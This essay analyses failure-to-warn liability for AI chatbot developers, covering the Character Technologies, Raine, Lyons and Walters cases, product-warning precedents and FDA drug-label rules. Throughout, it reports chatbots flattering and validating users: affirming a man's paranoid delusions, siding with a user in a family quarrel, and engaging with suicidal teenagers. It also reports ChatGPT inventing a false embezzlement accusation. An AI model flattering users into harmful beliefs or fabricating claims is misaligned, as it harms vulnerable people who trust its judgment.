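Character Technologies argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots write. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young male customers. She then considered whether the output was speech. The defendants had compared it with video game characters and social media posts, which the Constitution protects, but she thought they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned in a 2024 social media case whether a decision left to an AI tool still reflects a person's expressive choice.

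Conway left the question open, concluding only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. Another judge could decide that it is speech because developers work to shape how their models talk. The issue has already come up again in a federal suit over the Florida State University shooting, in which a widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

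The defense is weaker against a claim that the developer failed to warn users than against a claim that the chatbot should have said something else. Damages for a missing warning would not require any change to the chatbot's replies, but they would pressure the developer to speak, which raises a separate constitutional question about compelled warnings.

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a social network usually isn't liable for a user's defamatory post. Conway's order contains no ruling on Section 230. The statute is difficult to apply to chatbots because it doesn't protect anyone who helped create the information, even in part, and a chatbot composes its replies. A developer could argue that the replies derive from the user's prompts and from text that other people wrote.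 That argument is hard to reconcile with a claim that the replies are the developer's own protected expression. A developer that relies instead on its users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did, avoids some of this tension.

Courts have sometimes allowed failure-to-warn claims despite Section 230, even where other people supplied the content. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman said that the owner of a modeling website knew two men were using it to find victims but failed to warn her. The federal appeals court for California and neighboring states held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the owner could have given a warning without removing or editing users' posts. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 did bar a warning claim. A man's former boyfriend had impersonated him on a dating app, and the court considered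 the claim too closely tied to the impersonator's posts. A claim that a developer failed to warn about sycophancy looks more like the first case, since the warning would describe the developer's own model.

### The user's own acts

Courts have long hesitated to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody or control of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found no support for treating control of the app as equivalent to custody. The claim survived under the broader rule that a defendant who creates a foreseeable risk owes a duty of care.

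OpenAI makes the argument most directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, filed the suit in August 2025, after his suicide that April. In its answer that November, the company attributed the death at least in part to his "misuse" of ChatGPT and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited terms of use that required parental consent for minors and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards, and a help page that told users to verify what ChatGPT says.

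A manufacturer is generally responsible for misuse it could foresee, so the argument depends partly on what OpenAI expected. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so it would be hard to call such conversations unforeseeable now. But the company published that figure in October 2025, six months after Raine died, so his parents need evidence of what it knew earlier. The help page advises users to verify answers, but that doesn't warn a distressed teenager that the chatbot may go along with him.

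### The cases against OpenAI

*Raine* is now one of many suits before a single judge. California allows courts to coordinate cases that raise common questions, so that lawyers exchange evidence once and judges don't contradict each other, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination of twelve cases on February 3, 2026. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it.

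The lawyers who asked for coordination described eight original cases involving the same version of ChatGPT. All eight allege both design defects and failure to warn. The lawyers blamed features including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions." Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more San Francisco suits in October. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 coordinated cases by December 1.

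The parents of Zane Shamblin, whose case is in the group, plead the warning claim in fairly general terms. According to the law firm McGuireWoods's (2025) summary of their negligence count, they allege that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT's humanlike design concealed its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support, yet gave no adequate warning. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes covers neither danger. But the allegation doesn't specify the wording OpenAI should have used, and the company will probably ask for it.

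*Lyons v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco's federal court, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His estate says GPT-4o reinforced his belief that family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. Hagens Berman, the estate's law firm, quotes a reply in which ChatGPT called him "my brother in the Light" and said his habit of looking up was a response to a divine directive. The suit by Adams's estate is the First County Bank case in the coordinated group. Courthouse News reports that both estates make the same claims, including strict liability for failure to warn.

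On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the federal case, *Lyons*, or pause it until the state case was over. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that OpenAI might have known different things about self-harm and about violence toward others. If later judges agree, plaintiffs may have to prove both that OpenAI knew its model was sycophantic and that it knew sycophancy could contribute to the kind of injury they suffered. Seeborg decided only that the federal case need not wait for the state case. He did not decide whether the warning claim was sound, although Hagens Berman lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied."

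The two estates' suits also show why it matters who was supposed to receive the warning. A notice on Soelberg's screen might have reached him, though he was already delusional, but it would not have reached his mother.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether a chatbot developer is liable for failing to warn its users. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (November 2026) describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

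### Verdicts against social media companies

Juries have gone further in social media cases. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that state juries in New Mexico and California found prominent companies liable in March 2026 for harm to minors. New Mexico sued under consumer-protection law, which doesn't require software to be a product. The California case bears more directly on warnings because, according to press reports, jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn adequately of the danger to young users.

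The California plaintiffs won on negligence after the judge rejected their strict product liability claims in 2023. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI could also rely on negligence if the court finds that ChatGPT is not a product. But the verdict does not bind other courts, and the jury considered features that keep children scrolling. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is harder to separate from the content of its replies.

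### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could pass a law that settles whether chatbots are products or services. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue under federal law. Developers would be liable for failing to provide adequate instructions or warnings, among other things. Their terms of service could not waive users' rights under the act, which would weaken clauses that offer a chatbot "as is" and at the customer's own risk.

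Courts would still have to decide what counts as an adequate warning, and no statute can override the First Amendment. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and remains a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

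## Whether a general disclaimer is an adequate warning

Developers can answer a claim for failure to warn by pointing out that they already warn users. For example, ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A court would then have to decide whether the notice is adequate. Courts phrase the test differently, but a warning must generally identify the danger, convey how serious it is, explain how to avoid it, and catch users' attention. Judges developed the test for products such as pills, power tools and spray cans, and their decisions are not all consistent.

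### Stroke, saw guards and butane

Carole MacDonald was 26 when she began taking Ortho Pharmaceutical's contraceptive pill in 1973. The company warned on the dispenser of "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal." In a booklet, it added that clots could form in vital organs "such as the brain," estimated that one user in 2,000 was hospitalized with a clotting disorder each year, and listed symptoms that called for a doctor. MacDonald read both warnings, neither of which contained the word "stroke." In 1976 a clot blocked an artery in her brain, killing about a fifth of the tissue and leaving her permanently disabled. She testified that she hadn't known clotting could cause a stroke and would not have taken the pill if she had.

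In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (Abrams, 1985), the highest court in Massachusetts reinstated a jury verdict for MacDonald that the trial judge had overturned. Justice Abrams wrote that Ortho owed users reasonable notice of the "nature, gravity, and likelihood" of side effects it knew or could have known about. A warning can also fail because it comes too late, sounds reluctant or lacks urgency. The jurors might have thought that leaving out the word "stroke" softened the warning, or that some people fear lasting disability more than death. Ortho argued that it had followed federal labeling rules, but Abrams held that even full compliance would not settle the matter. Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that a booklet about life-threatening clots in the brain had surely told readers enough. The dissent has some force, because after an injury a plaintiff can often find a word that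 the warning lacked.

In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (Wilkinson, 1999), Wilson Hood lost a similar argument about a miter saw. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the blade guards. The day after he bought it, Hood unscrewed the guards because they kept the blade from passing through a thick piece of wood. He worked without them for about twenty minutes, until the blade flew off, severed part of his thumb and cut his leg. Hood had read the manual and most of the labels, but he thought the guards were only there to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade. He argued that Ryobi should have told him the blade could come off.

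The federal appeals court that covers Maryland ruled for Ryobi without a trial. Chief Judge Wilkinson wrote that Maryland "does not require an encyclopedic warning." Under Maryland law, the test is whether the benefits of a more detailed warning outweigh its drawbacks, which go beyond the cost of printing. Wilkinson cited the law professors Henderson and Twerski's concern that as manufacturers add more lines, labels become too long to read and too technical to understand. Ryobi said it had sold thousands of these saws, and Hood could point to only one similar accident, some fifteen years earlier.

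In *Pavlik v. Lane Limited/Tobacco Exporters International* (Becker, 1998), even a plain instruction was not clearly an adequate warning. Stephen Pavlik, 20, died after deliberately inhaling butane. The can on his bureau said "DO NOT BREATHE SPRAY" on its back panel. Chief Judge Becker, of the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, had "serious doubts" about this warning because it did not indicate that the danger was grave, and he left its adequacy to a jury. He also adopted a standard from an earlier Pennsylvania case, under which a warning must catch the attention of likely users, inform them of the dangers and tell them how to avoid them. The warning's placement, type size and color all matter.

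Pavlik also owned two cans of another brand, labeled with a warning that inhaling the contents "may be harmful or even fatal." This warning did not end the case either. It was on the back in small type and ran into cautions about heat and children, and an expert objected that "contents" might suggest that only inhaling a whole can was dangerous. The sellers pointed to testimony that Pavlik's mother had called butane dangerous. Becker thought her remark might have been less informative than the warning on the can, since she didn't say why butane was dangerous or which uses to avoid.

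The main difference between *Hood* and *MacDonald* is what the user had to know to stay safe. Hood had to leave the guards on, and obeying that instruction would have prevented his accident whatever he believed the reason for it was. Wilkinson relied on this point. No comparable precaution would have let MacDonald take the pill without risking a clot. She had to decide whether its benefits were worth the risk, which she couldn't do well without understanding the risk.

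Following the instruction would have saved Pavlik too, so a clear instruction isn't always sufficient. Ryobi's labels warned of "serious injury," whereas nothing on the butane can indicated that breathing the spray could kill. People are more likely to break a rule when they see little risk in doing so. The contrast is also partly procedural, because the judges in *Hood* decided that no reasonable jury could find the warnings inadequate, while those in *MacDonald* and *Pavlik* decided only that a jury could. The three courts also applied the law of three different states.

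### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI's disclaimers have already helped it win a lawsuit. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a suit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's account of the case, ChatGPT accurately summarized passages that Riehl pasted in. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it couldn't open documents online, but after he tried repeatedly, it told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. That was false, and Riehl knew it within about an hour and a half. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

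Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, for three reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as a statement of fact. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, let alone that it knew the statement was false. He also admitted that he had suffered no harm. The disclaimers supported the first two reasons because they told Riehl that ChatGPT could be wrong and were evidence that OpenAI had taken care.

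A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, welcomed the ruling because it gives AI companies a reason to be open about problems with their products. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that such a weak case offers limited lessons. But he added that if disclaimers like these can defeat a defamation claim, this type of lawsuit has no future.

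A lawsuit by an injured user would raise a different question from a defamation suit, which depends on how a reader understood a statement about somebody else. OpenAI won partly because Riehl, the reader, didn't believe the statement, and Walters, the person it was about, had never needed a warning about how to use ChatGPT. A user who sues for failure to warn did believe the chatbot and was harmed as a result. The court would have to ask why the notice didn't lead that user to doubt the chatbot, as it had led Riehl to.

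Cason's reasoning about knowledge doesn't apply to a warning case either. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would invent facts. Cason answered that this standard would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. In a warning case, knowledge of a danger creates the duty, and the developer can meet that duty by telling users about the danger, without eliminating every error.

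Riehl had also received more than a general disclaimer. The line under the text box then mentioned "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts," which describes the error he encountered. During the conversation, ChatGPT told him that it couldn't read the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and Cason relied on both statements. Those statements were specific warnings given when he needed them, so the ruling supports a bare "can make mistakes" disclaimer less than it first appears to.

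The decision comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. According to Walters's brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), that court had refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. OpenAI won only after the parties had gathered evidence, including Riehl's admission that he knew the claim was false.

### What "check important info" tells the user

ChatGPT's current notice reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The first sentence has to convey both the danger and its seriousness, and the second has to explain how to avoid the danger. How well they do this depends on what the chatbot got wrong.

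The notice works best for invented citations. Suppose a woman representing herself in court asks ChatGPT for precedents and receives a case that doesn't exist. Looking it up in a legal database takes a minute and will usually expose the error. "Mistakes" is a weak word for a made-up case, but as in *Hood*, a user who follows the instruction avoids the harm without knowing exactly what could go wrong. However, the notice doesn't specify where to check, and a user who asks the chatbot itself may get the kind of false confirmation Willison described. Adding "outside this chat" would mostly fix this.

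Lawyers have even less excuse, since they are responsible for whatever they sign. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that AI-invented cases are a foreseeable engineering risk, so a lawyer who files one can't call it unforeseeable. The same reasoning makes it hard for a developer to claim it didn't foresee the problem. The paper adds that courts have no settled product-liability rules for failures in AI legal research, but suggests that liability for the companies that sell such tools may become viable.

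It is harder to decide whether a general disclaimer adequately warns about wrong drug doses. A parent who asks how much fever medicine to give a small child can compare the answer with the package or call a pharmacist, so the advice to "check" is usable. But the word "mistakes" suggests nothing worse than inconvenience, a fault similar to the one Becker found in the butane label. OpenAI could reply, and a jury could accept, that every parent knows too much medicine is dangerous and needs to be told only that the chatbot may be wrong.

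A user who asks a chatbot about a dose by writing "I usually take double, that's fine, right?" is asking for approval, and a sycophantic model is more likely to give it. Because the answer seems to confirm his habit, he may see no need to check further. He wouldn't learn from a general disclaimer that the chatbot may be agreeing because of what he wrote, in which case its answer is weak evidence that the dose is safe.

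The notice to "check important info" is least useful when a user asks who was at fault in a quarrel. In the Christmas dispute over the pregnancy announcement, the user could have checked every fact in GPT-4o's reply and found nothing wrong. The error was in the judgment that the user had done nothing to feel guilty about, which can't be looked up in a reference source. Asking other people might well have helped, since the forum's readers blamed the user even though they had only the user's own account, but the notice does little to suggest doing that.

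The notice therefore fails the standard that Becker adopted in two ways when users ask about quarrels. It doesn't warn them that the chatbot tends to take their side, and its instruction doesn't help them find out when the chatbot has done so. Like Pavlik's mother's remark, it warns that something is wrong without specifying what, or in which uses. Wilkinson's argument in *Hood* doesn't make the notice adequate, because a user could follow the instruction faithfully and still reach the wrong verdict.

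Henderson and Twerski propose that plaintiffs should have to produce a better warning. A user could offer something like this: "ChatGPT tends to take your side in personal disputes, even when you are wrong. Describe the dispute without saying which person is you." This warning has 23 words, compared with seven in the general disclaimer, and includes the flaw, the situation and a precaution. It omits the consequences, which a court that followed *MacDonald* might also want included, particularly if the lawsuit concerned a delusion or a suicide.

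Users also have to notice a warning. Chatbot notices tend to be small and permanent, and they look the same under a recipe as under advice to a suicidal person. In a Mondaq article for companies facing such lawsuits, the law firm Arnold & Porter says failure-to-warn claims often depend on the "visibility, timing and repetition" of warnings, not just on whether the terms of service contain one. The firm suggests companies consider showing warnings at moments of heightened risk, repeating them in long sessions and adapting them for minors and parents. It also expects defendants to argue that their warnings were adequate as a matter of law, especially where the chatbot expressly disclaimed giving medical or professional advice. A developer whose only notice was the seven-word one would have more trouble making that argument.

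### The case for keeping disclaimers general

General disclaimers have an advantage over specific warnings when models change quickly, because they stay true of every version. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days, so a carefully drafted warning about that version could have been out of date before anyone approved it. Models also have many flaws, and if a notice named only some, users might assume that the chatbot was reliable in every other respect.

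The strongest argument for a general disclaimer may be that long warnings go unread, which Wilkinson accepted in *Hood*. Suppose, for illustration, that half of users read a one-line notice and that each further line loses a tenth of the remaining readers. Only about 19% would finish a ten-line notice, so a serious warning at the bottom would reach less than 40% as many people as it would alone. Warnings for the pill that injured MacDonald grew in this way. In 1978 federal regulators changed the rule for the dispenser to include eight examples of serious side effects to warn about. "Stroke" came fifth, after terms such as "thrombophlebitis" and "retinal artery thrombosis."

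These points are good reasons to keep a warning short, but they don't show that it has to be vague. Ryobi's short labels were specific because they named the part to leave in place. Wilkinson contrasted them with the warnings in an earlier Maryland case, *Klein v. Sears, Roebuck* (1992), where the court found phrases such as "never leave tool running unattended" too vague to excuse a saw without guards. *Klein* concerned the saw's design, so it doesn't settle what makes a warning adequate, but "check important info" is closer to the warnings in that case than to Ryobi's labels.

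A warning about sycophancy can also stay accurate as models change quickly, because it doesn't need to give a rate. The rate varies between versions, but tests found the tendency in both 2023 and 2025. Developers can also rewrite an on-screen notice far more easily than a butane company can recall its cans, and they can remove the notice if the flaw disappears.

A developer also doesn't have to list every flaw. Weighing costs against benefits, as in *Hood*, favors a specific warning when a flaw is serious, hard for users to see and possible to guard against. Sycophancy in personal advice meets these conditions better than most flaws, while the general notice can cover a miscounted column. A printed label has to show every buyer the same text, but a chatbot could display the sentence about disputes only when a user brings one up. That would avoid much of the clutter, though the developer would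 need software to recognize such conversations, and it would sometimes miss them.

*Your AI sycophant will see you now*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, proposes a stronger general disclaimer rather than a specific one. Before each conversation, a prominent notice would say that the chatbot has no professional license and that users shouldn't depend on it for medical, legal or financial advice. Congress could give legal protection to companies that display it. The notice would be cheap to display and easy to understand, and it would help with the drug dose. But it wouldn't cover a family quarrel, and the proposed wording doesn't mention flattery. Congress would also have to grant the protection clearly, because in *MacDonald* compliance with federal wording did not protect the manufacturer from a state-law claim.

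A blanket instruction not to rely on a chatbot is also less persuasive if the developer encourages people to rely on it. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), which examines AI under American law on unfair and deceptive practices, argues that disclaimers are unlikely to protect companies whose chatbots exist to give advice. It cites a court that rejected a fuel-card company's defense because "tiny, inscrutable print" did not correct the impression its advertisements had made. In England, *Chatbots duty of care*, an article in the magazine Counsel, argues that it would be odd if a general disclaimer eliminated a paid human adviser's duty. It predicts that courts will consider everything the user was told, including what the chatbot itself wrote.

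Other legal writing favors telling users about the particular danger. *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* (Gordon-Tapiero, 2025) argues that companies offering companions they know harm vulnerable users should "at the very least" warn those users of the risks. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) reports the view of the attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 that state law already requires companies to warn users of applicable risks. Neither position proves that a specific warning would change users' behavior, and TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that found warning labels on chatbots may be a weak safeguard.

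Requiring specific warnings could give developers another reason not to look for flaws. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to deter leading developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules could solve this problem, and calls for government bodies or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate their models' risks properly.

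## How drug labels turn a known side effect into a specific warning

Federal rules require American drug makers to name a medicine's important side effects, not just say that it may have some. Drug makers must also give the frequency of these effects where they know it and explain how to avoid or manage them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves prescription drugs, also approves their labels. What FDA calls a label is mainly a long document for doctors, not the sticker on the bottle. Suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people taking antidepressants began as a suspected side effect and became the subject of FDA's most prominent type of warning. Researchers still disagree about whether that warning did more good than harm.

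### From the first reports to a warning

Under the federal reporting rule, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a drug maker must first review every adverse event it hears about from any source, including unpublished papers. An event counts whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. If the event is serious, such as a death or a hospital stay, and does not appear on the current label, the company must report it to FDA within 15 calendar days. Other events go into periodic reports, which the company files quarterly for three years after approval and then annually.

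An event can count as missing from the label even if the label lists a broader term that covers it. For example, if a label lists only "cerebral vascular accidents," the general term for strokes, the rule treats a clot that traveled to the brain as unexpected because it is more specific. By that standard, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would cover almost no specific harm, and OpenAI would have to report nearly every serious case within 15 days. The rule also lets a drug maker file a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm. No such rule covers chatbot developers, and plaintiffs already quote OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update against the company.

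For antidepressants, the decisive evidence came from clinical trials. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) recount in *Duty to Warn* that in May 2003 the British regulator advised against paroxetine for patients under 18, and that the FDA issued its own advisory days later. Companies had recorded suicidal events inconsistently, so the FDA commissioned specialists at Columbia University to reclassify them without knowing who had taken the drug. Across 23 trials in young people, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behavior were 71% higher on antidepressants than on placebo (95% confidence interval 14% to 177%). Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but most trials had excluded actively suicidal patients, and all participants saw clinicians often. The FDA ordered the warning in October 2004 and later extended it to young adults.

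Under *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017), a drug maker must warn of any hazard that matters to patient care once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association," so FDA does not have to wait for proof. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) lists factors for weighing that evidence, including the number of reports, whether the event is more common on the drug than on placebo, whether it is more common at larger doses, whether it stops when the patient stops the drug, and whether related drugs cause it.

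Several of these factors apply to sycophancy. Models approve of users' conduct more often than human advisers do, approving replies changed people's judgment in experiments, and models from different companies show the same tendency. The evidence on psychosis is weaker because it consists mostly of case reports, in which the chatbot's replies came before or during the crisis. Still, a drug maker with dozens of such reports and a plausible mechanism would struggle to justify waiting until the cause was settled before warning users.

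A maker can also strengthen a warning before FDA approves the new wording. eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* allows it to distribute the drug with the new warning as soon as FDA receives the request, whereas a change to the drug's formula generally requires approval first. The stronger warning must reflect newly acquired information and rest on sufficient evidence of causation, as FDA (2008) confirmed when it amended the rule. Changes to Highlights, the summary at the front of the label, still need prior approval, as do most changes to the leaflets that some patients receive. A chatbot developer can change its notice or its model overnight without anyone's approval, so it has less excuse for delay.

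The most prominent warning is the boxed warning, which the FDA may require for risks that could lead to death or serious injury. According to the 2011 guidance, a boxed warning is appropriate for a reaction so serious that doctors must weigh it against the drug's benefits, or a serious one that careful use can prevent. The first boxed warning on antidepressants gave the rates of suicidal thoughts or behavior among young patients in the trials, about 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo.

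### Frequency tables and trivial effects

For each entry in the warnings section, FDA asks for a short description of the reaction, a numerical estimate of the risk, the risk factors, and steps that reduce the reaction's likelihood or severity, as far as these are known and matter to the prescribing decision. It tells drug makers to avoid words such as "rare," which have no agreed meaning, and phrases such as "use with caution," which don't tell a doctor what to do. The chatbot disclaimer "Check important info" has much the same problem.

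Drug makers usually present common reactions in a table, with the rate on the drug beside the rate on placebo. The comparison is needed because sick people often get worse without any drug, but it is only honest if patients are counted in the right group. In a large, publicly funded trial of treatments for depressed teenagers, 10 of the 109 who took fluoxetine (Prozac) had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 3 of the 112 on placebo. As Spielmans and colleagues point out, the trial team later put the placebo figure at 12 by counting everyone originally assigned to placebo, even though nine of the 12 were taking an antidepressant when the event occurred. On that count, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

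Figures on chatbot behavior also need a comparison, because a model's high rate of endorsing users' actions would be unremarkable if human advisers endorsed them just as often.

FDA also discourages drug makers from listing every side effect. Its *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) warns that exhaustive lists of minor or unrelated events "tend to obscure the more clinically meaningful information." A rare but minor reaction belongs on the label only if strong evidence shows that the drug caused it, while a serious one needs only a good reason for suspicion, even if it is rare. For injuries that drugs typically cause, such as liver necrosis, a single case can be enough. FDA redesigned the whole label in the same year. According to its *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006), labels had become so long and complex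 that doctors had difficulty finding the most critical information.

These rules partly answer developers who fear that specific warnings would multiply until nobody read them. A developer that followed the rules would mention sycophancy in personal advice and leave out overpraised poems. But the rules would exclude some of the evidence that plaintiffs often cite. FDA's example is heart attacks among elderly patients in a trial, which don't belong on the label if they are no more frequent than expected without the drug. For the same reason, OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania would not justify a warning by itself. Transcripts in which a chatbot confirmed a user's delusion as it developed would be better grounds.

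### Who receives the warning

Most of the text on a drug label is for doctors. In *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), which concerned eye damage from chloroquine, a federal appeals court described the prescribing doctor as a "learned intermediary" between the drug's maker and the patient. Under the rule that grew out of such cases, a maker that adequately warns the doctor generally doesn't have to warn the patient. The doctor knows the drug and the patient, so they can weigh the risk for that person and explain it in conversation.

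Courts have made exceptions where that reasoning fails. A maker may have to warn patients directly when it supplies a vaccine for a mass immunization program in which no doctor assesses each person. In *MacDonald*, the stroke case, the Massachusetts court required direct warnings about the contraceptive pill, partly because healthy women choose it for themselves and may see the prescriber only once a year. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court added an exception for drugs marketed directly to patients, reasoning that the company had advertised its contraceptive implant to women and could have warned them the same way.

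FDA requires some warnings to go directly to patients, even where state law would let a maker warn only the doctor. It has required leaflets for women taking the pill since 1970. For certain other drugs, including antidepressants, pharmacists must hand out a Medication Guide in plain language. FDA requires a guide if the information could help prevent serious harm, if patients need to know about a serious risk when deciding whether to take the drug, or if the drug works only when patients follow the directions closely. In October 2026, Britain's medicines regulator also announced new and updated antidepressant information for patients (MHRA, 2026). *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) describes a card about suicidal behavior that pharmacies could stock before it becomes more widely available in medicine packs.

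Chatbots resemble the exceptions more than the rule. Developers market them to the public, users decide when to ask for advice, and nobody with medical training or knowledge of the user stands between them. A business that builds an app on a developer's model might claim to be an intermediary, but it rarely knows its users as a doctor knows a patient.

### What the antidepressant warning did

FDA put a boxed warning on antidepressants so that doctors would watch young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts. In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and kept the 11 that met their standards for research design. Only one measured monitoring, and it found no evidence of an increase. Visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40%, according to The Hospitalist. In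 seven studies, antidepressant treatment or use fell by 20% to 50%, as Drugs.com reported in *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* After the warnings, suicides rose markedly, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers treat as a proxy for suicide attempts. Soumerai urged FDA to consider moving the warning out of the box or removing it.

Spielmans and colleagues had already criticized two of the best-known studies behind this argument. In 2007, Gibbons and colleagues blamed the warning for a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004, but FDA ordered the boxed warning only in October 2004, and the rate hardly changed in 2005. The timing is a good reason to doubt that the boxed warning caused the rise, but a weaker reason to doubt that the whole series of warnings did, since the series began in 2003. Lu and colleagues linked the drop in prescriptions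 to more drug poisonings, but prescriptions in their data had changed by less than one percentage point. Such a small change can be consistent with the large declines in the 2024 review, which are relative. If 2% of young people take antidepressants, a 40% fall is less than one percentage point. But the small change does make it harder to attribute a large rise in suicide attempts to lost treatment.

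Poisonings are also a doubtful proxy for suicide attempts. Two researchers whose study Lu and colleagues had cited to support the proxy replied that it was not a good measure. Mad in America (2025), a site critical of psychiatric drugs, adds that deliberate drug poisonings fell after the warning and that the results depend on which years researchers include. In a separate exchange, Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues replied to Spielmans and colleagues in *Response to "Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides"* that nobody can issue a national warning to a random sample of the population, so strong before-and-after designs are the best evidence available.

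The trials that led to the warning avoid this problem because researchers assigned patients to the drug or placebo at random. But the trials measured suicidal thoughts and behavior, not deaths. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes from studies that follow individual patients that antidepressants do not increase completed suicide in younger people. *Duty to Warn* (Goodman and Storch, 2020) praises the defense by Spielmans and colleagues but notes that it rests mostly on correlations. Goodman chaired the FDA advisory committee whose hearings led to the boxed warning.

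The evidence that care declined after the warnings is stronger than the evidence for either side's claims about deaths. In the Cato Institute's *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026), Khan and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that doctors diagnosed major depression less often to protect themselves legally, because the diagnosis would have raised the question of prescribing an antidepressant. They propose moving the boxed warning to the ordinary warnings section. A reply in the same magazine accepts that exaggerated warnings are a legitimate concern but defends keeping the box.

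If Khan and colleagues are right, part of the trouble was that doctors may not have time to monitor a teenager every week, and not prescribing is easier. Chatbot users have no doctor as an intermediary, but they could also respond in a way the developer didn't intend. A lonely user who reads only that the chatbot can worsen delusions might stop using it and talk to nobody. A warning should therefore give the user something manageable to do instead.

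### Whether an approved label protects the maker

Drug makers have often argued that once FDA has approved a label, a jury can't hold them liable under state law for omitting a warning, because federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. This doctrine is called preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court mostly rejected the argument for brand-name prescription drugs. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by direct injection into a vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The approved label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use a safer intravenous drip. The Court upheld the jury's verdict for Levine by six votes to three because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval. Preemption protects a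 maker only if there is clear evidence that FDA would have refused the change.

The Supreme Court defined such evidence in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019). Hundreds of patients said Merck had failed to warn them that its bone drug Fosamax could lead to unusual thighbone fractures. Merck pointed out that FDA had rejected its proposed warning in 2009. The Court held that a company must show that it fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA told the company it would not approve one. It also held that judges, not juries, decide whether the company has shown this.

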